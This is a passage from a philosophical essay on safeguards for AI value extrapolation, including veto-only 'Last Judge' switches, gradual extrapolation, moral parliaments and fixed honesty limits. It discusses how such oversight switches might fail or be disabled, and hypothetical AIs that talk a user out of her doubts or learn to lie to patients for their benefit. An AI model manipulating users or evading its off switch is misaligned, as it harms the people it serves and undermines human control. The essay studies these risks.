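*Constructive Alignment* tries to regulate how a system changes its user over months or years. Its authors, Kanwal and Tran (2026), argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that using an AI inevitably changes them. They therefore propose limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve a person's well-being. One limit is reflective endorsement. If τ is everything that happens up to time T, and θ_T is what the person prefers at the end, the system must keep

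D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how strongly the later person would wish that things had gone differently, and ε is the most regret the designers allow.

This rule would stop an assistant from indulging Ruth in ways she would soon regret, but it protects only the doubts she still has at T. If the assistant had spent a year talking her out of her unease by then, she might endorse every transfer, and D would be close to zero.

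Other rules from Kanwal and Tran could help. One limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Another is that a system should not worsen factual errors that shape what a person wants, which would rule out telling Ruth that her father has more money than he needs. A third is that a system unsure of what someone wants should keep that person's options open, which for Ruth would usually mean leaving the money where it is.

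However, Kanwal and Tran also want to limit conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Ruth's unease conflicts with her wish to be paid, and removing either would reduce that conflict. The limit on influence could also slow down an assistant that was helping the ashamed Fred to hate Steve less. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve violence, addiction or discrimination. They describe these limits as only one possible set and leave the measurements and thresholds open. The system aims at the user's well-being, so Ruth's father counts only as far as she cares about him or the designers include him.

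Philosophers proposed AI moral advisers before chatbots became common. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu describe software modeled partly on Firth's ideal observer, except that it would start from the user's own moral principles instead of a single standard for everyone. It could tell Ruth that taking the money was inconsistent with her belief in honesty. But it would have advised Huck badly by confirming his belief that he should report Jim.

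Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) propose a "Socratic assistant" that would ask users what they mean, point out gaps in their arguments and supply missing facts, but leave the verdict to them. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbots might do less harm if they asked questions before validating anything, but did not test this.

Much would depend on which questions the assistant asked. If it asked Ruth what her brother would say about her figures, she might see the weakness in her argument. If it asked where her unease came from, she might remember her strict grandmother and stop worrying. Both questions are reasonable, and an assistant designed only to encourage clear thinking might ask either one first. Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels (2023) suggest giving people several AI mentors with different moral outlooks, so that none of them controls the conversation. That would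 give Ruth a better chance of hearing an objection, unless she kept going back to the one that agreed with her.

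## Can an extrapolation procedure keep the safeguards?

Ruth can go back to the AI mentor that agrees with her, but designers could build safeguards into the procedure that works out what a wiser Ruth would want. Writers on AI and on moral uncertainty have proposed several that might work. Whether they would protect her father depends on what makes the wiser Ruth more harmful, which could be better excuses, weaker inhibitions or more power. A trait still counts as a flaw only if it wrongs other people.

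### Stopping is easier than starting

In his 2004 rules, Yudkowsky wanted an AI to respect a predicted "no" more readily than it acted on a predicted "yes". The AI would give a wish less weight the further it lay from what the present person could understand, and the weight would fall much faster for a wish to do something than for a wish to prevent something. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

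Suppose, with invented rates, that each step away from the present Ruth takes 50% off the force of a "do this" but only 10% off a "stop". After three steps, a "do this" keeps 12.5% of its force and a "stop" keeps about 73%. It would take six Ruths at that distance who wanted the transfer to outweigh one who objected. The objector doesn't need an argument, so her unease works much as it does when the present Ruth closes the form.

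This rule protects fairly well against better excuses. It protects less well against weaker inhibitions, because a distant Ruth will say "stop" only if something still bothers her. It can also block good acts. A nervous Ruth might object to calling the doctor, and the Fred who is proud of his hatred might object to losing it.

Yudkowsky demoted these rules to possible later additions because of a different worry. If every large change needs broad agreement, and so does any change to that requirement, people may never get away from the programmers' first attempt.

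### A judge who can only say no

Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted result before the AI acted on it and send back only a 1 to approve it or a 0 to reject it. Arbital suggests that if the judge sends a 0, the programmers should learn nothing else. The judge, a volunteer, might even sit in a room with explosives that a 0 would set off. These measures are so drastic because programmers who could see the result would be tempted to override it. Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the process but not steer its outcome, and would allow them about three attempts in total.

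Suppose the present Ruth judged her own extrapolation and saw her wiser self emptying her father's account. She could stop it because it made her feel sick, without having to find the mistake in her wiser self's reasoning, which she probably couldn't do. She couldn't use her role as judge to get any money. The procedure wouldn't have changed her, so she would still feel uneasy about taking the money. This would protect her father from both better excuses and weaker inhibitions, as long as she didn't read the excuses for so long that they persuaded her. But she would get to decide only once, and Yudkowsky expects that at some point the AI will run with no further chance to stop it.

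He also doubts that the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks something about even a very good future is bound to horrify us, so a judge's horror is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

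Yudkowsky suggests choosing a tolerant, broad-minded judge. This would reduce the risk of blocking moral progress, but such a person may also be less likely to feel sick at a result that should sicken people.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on LessWrong, describes other ways for the veto to fail. The switch might malfunction. It might also trigger so often that a sensible team concluded it was faulty and disabled it, especially if a rival was about to launch a worse AI. The post is mainly about versions in which the judge is also an extrapolated person, so the veto belongs to whatever mind the extrapolation produces. In one scenario, the designers misunderstand what a human mind is and produce a judge that knows it did not start out as a human. The judge dislikes the plan but lets it go ahead because it is even more uncomfortable about overruling humans.

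The post does not oppose off switches. It compares them to seatbelts, which are useful unless they convince the driver that crashes are harmless.

### Small steps

Christiano suggested, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay about idealized values, that an extrapolation could also proceed so gradually that no single change would be hard to judge. The present person would approve a small improvement, the improved person would approve the next one, and so on. Carlsmith replied that it would be reasonable to defer to a self produced in this way, including about how to continue the process.

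It matters that the approval comes before each change, because the person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips also approved afterwards. Requiring later approval could even do harm. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes Dave, who approves of an extrapolation only if it produces Dave. If designers accepted only results that approved of the procedure, they would favor minds like Dave's and reject minds that had doubts about how they were made, possibly including the most scrupulous version of Ruth.

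Small steps would protect Ruth's father from a sudden change in her values, but not from a gradual one. Suppose Ruth starts out sure that she should take nothing for looking after him, then decides that he would want to cover her bus fares, which are $500 a year. A Ruth who takes bus fares thinks a small wage of $5,000 would be reasonable too. A Ruth on a small wage looks up the market rate, which is $30,000. A Ruth on the market rate notices that nobody paid her for the previous five years, and works out that her father owes her $150,000. He has $120,000, so she takes all of it. Each Ruth approved the next step, but the first would be horrified by the last.

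Moral progress can look just like this. Someone in 1800 who opposed slavery but objected to interracial marriage might have come to accept black neighbors, then black colleagues, and finally a black son-in-law. That outcome would have horrified them at the start too, so letting people veto their eventual values would block both kinds of change.

Christiano himself thinks the method soon loses its value. It can deal with obvious problems, such as the risk of extinction, but then people face hard questions about which idealizations are best. He adds that even the simplest step involves a value judgment, because people have conflicting desires and a change can shift the balance between them. The bus fares may have shifted the balance for Ruth by getting her used to the idea that her father owed her something.

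Another reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed sending copies of a person into a locked room to explore a risky line of thought. An unchanged copy outside would read their conclusions only if they passed a lie detector test while saying they had found nothing dangerous to think about. The test would catch liars, but a Ruth who believed that her father owed her $150,000 would pass. Carlsmith points out that any added supervisors might need supervising too. He pictures "an unending army of ethereal Joes", none of whom can move until all their supervisors have arrived.

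### A parliament inside one person

An extrapolation might do less damage if it didn't have to settle every disagreement within a person. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, in which case she should order the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. She divides the other 60% among three views on which the pie is wrong. If she acts on the theory she finds most likely, she will order the pie even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

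In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposes imagining a parliament instead, where each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates then bargain and vote. Someone who was 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on other issues to win the one they care about most.

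Suppose Ruth is 70% confident that looking after her father entitles her to run his affairs, and 30% confident that his affairs are his own. The first view favors moving the money and calling a doctor when he says he doesn't want one. The second view opposes both. The table compares three ways to decide.

| Rule | Move the money or leave it? | Call the doctor or not? |
|---|---|---|
| The view with the most votes wins | Moves it | Calls |
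| Each view's chance of winning equals its share of the votes | 70% chance of moving it | 70% chance of calling |
| Any view with at least 20% of the votes has a veto | Leaves it | Doesn't call |

The veto protects her father's savings but may put his health at risk, and majority voting does the reverse. Newberry and Ord lean towards the rule in the middle row, partly because it gives minorities some power. On its own, that rule would protect the money poorly, because Ruth can ask again the next day. If she held a fresh vote on five evenings, the chance that the money was still there would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

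Bargaining could do better than any of the three. Suppose the larger party cares five times as much about the doctor as about the money, and the smaller party the reverse. If each party's lesser issue is worth 1 point, then without a deal the larger party can expect 0.7 × (5 + 1) = 4.2 points and the smaller one 0.3 × (5 + 1) = 1.8. If they agree to call the doctor and leave the money alone, each gets 5, and Ruth's doubt about the money has its full effect where it matters most.

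The parliament makes Ruth less likely to act on one good excuse as if it were certain. But if an enhancement gave her enough good excuses, her confidence in her father's rights might fall from 30% to 3%, and the party representing those rights would lose most of its seats. Designers could prevent this by fixing the number of seats before the enhancement, but then her mistaken views would also keep their seats, however much she learned.

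A parliament of moral theories also leaves out feelings, such as Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim. Huck had no doubt that morality required him to report Jim, so a parliament of the theories he believed in would have voted unanimously to turn Jim in. It could have protected Jim only if Huck's feelings had seats too, and nobody has a good method for deciding how many to give them.

### Limits that no wish can override

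Fixed limits don't depend on how much of a person's doubt remains after extrapolation. *Position* proposes a floor in which competence is the goal, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how an AI may pursue it. Even a large benefit doesn't justify breaking these limits. If the AI has no acceptable way to pursue the goal, it can always refuse.

The paper gives a good reason for treating honesty as a limit rather than one goal among many. An AI trained only to get good results might find that patients stick to a treatment if the AI exaggerates its benefits. It would then learn to lie to people for their own good, which a fixed limit rules out.

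In Ruth's case, such limits mainly protect against better excuses and greater power. The AI wouldn't help her hide transfers from the bank, however good her argument was. The limits work like Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions, except that they bind the AI rather than Ruth, who could still make the transfers herself. They would also stop the AI from lying to protect her father, for example by telling Ruth that her brother had started checking the account.

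Someone has to choose the limits. *Position* says this needs no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and AI safety institutes already do much of this. It proposes that developers publish each version of the limits with the reasons for it, and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge them. It acknowledges that its own choice of limits comes from a particular tradition, but argues that people can check them against something other than majority opinion. For example, they can check a factual claim against the facts.

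Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes might add such a bill later.

Huck's lie to the slave hunters shows how a reasonable limit on lying can be wrong in a particular case. An AI in the canoe could have refused to help them, since *Position* doesn't require it to carry out every lawful request. But it couldn't have told them that the man on the raft was white, and if it had said nothing, they might have gone to look. People could later add an exception for lies that protect someone from violence or enslavement. Yet Jim could not have asked for one, because the people who made Missouri's rules did not recognize his right to challenge them.

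Making the limits easier to revise would help people like Jim, but also people like Ruth, who would have excellent arguments for an exception for unpaid carers. Publishing each version would at least let her brother see the exception and object.

### Answering to the people affected

If Ruth changes enough, all the protections inside her weaken, but her father's objection doesn't, because it is in his head. CEV gives other people some power by extrapolating everyone's values together. According to Arbital, a small group who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could probably prevent it, since most other people would gain little from it, but the animals would still depend on that group's concern.

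*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a more direct protection, which is to give each person meaningful influence over whether an AI adopts preferences that refer to them. Fred's wish to kill Steve refers to Steve, so the AI could not adopt it without taking Steve's view into account, however wise or wholehearted Fred had become. This would help against all three dangers, at least for acts carried out through the AI. If Fred found a better excuse, for example, it would have to satisfy Steve, who has the most reason to look for the flaw in it.

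The wording also handles some prejudices well. If two people want to marry, their wish refers to them and not to the neighbors who find the marriage disgusting. But the influence can't be an absolute veto, because Steve's wish for the AI to stop Fred refers to Fred, who would certainly object.

A person's doubts might also give them a reason to answer to others. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, investigate whether people who are uncertain about morality should favor laws that they can justify to those who disagree. If Ruth is 30% confident that the transfer is theft, she has some reason to ask whether her father could accept it. This safeguard could fail if Ruth were enhanced, because she might no longer be uncertain. Her duty to ask him would then have to rest on his claim to the money, whatever she had come to believe.

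Many of those affected can't answer. Ruth's father doesn't know about the transfers, and animals and small children can't follow the argument. Someone would have to speak for them. Ruth normally speaks for her father, but her brother would be a better choice for this question.

### Which mistake can people undo?

All these protections sometimes preserve a prejudice and sometimes lose a safeguard. Suppose people think a hesitation is 30% likely to be a safeguard and 70% likely to be a prejudice. Suppose also that losing a safeguard for good does 100 units of harm, while keeping a prejudice does 10 units a year (these harm figures are invented). The table shows the expected harm over 20 years.

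| Policy | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Keep the hesitation for all 20 years | 0.7 × 200 = 140 |
| Remove it for good now | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Keep it for 2 years, find out what it does, then decide | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| Remove it for a trial, and restore it after 20 units of harm if it was a safeguard | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |

Keeping the hesitation permanently is the worst policy here, even though losing a safeguard is much worse than putting up with a prejudice for a year. The two policies that let people correct a mistake do best, which is a reason to prefer waiting over a permanent ban and a trial over a permanent change.

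The trial looks best only if someone will actually restore the hesitation. As with the reversal test, Ruth may not want her unease back once it has gone, so she would have to give someone else the power to restore it before the trial began. If nobody could restore it, the trial would amount to a permanent removal, with an expected harm of 30, and waiting would be better. But waiting is better only if people use the two years to find out what the hesitation does.

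Who is harmed also matters. The 10 units of harm a year fall on the people the prejudice is against, and they may not consider two more years of it cautious. If Huck had taken two years to examine his feelings about slavery, Jim would have been the one harmed by the delay.

But asking which mistake people could undo might have helped Huck choose between his guilt about Miss Watson and his sympathy for Jim. If he wrongly helped Jim escape, someone could later pay Miss Watson for her loss. If he wrongly handed Jim over, her family could sell him far away, and Huck might never find him. Huck could have seen this without settling whether slavery was wrong, but only if he counted what happened to Jim as a loss.
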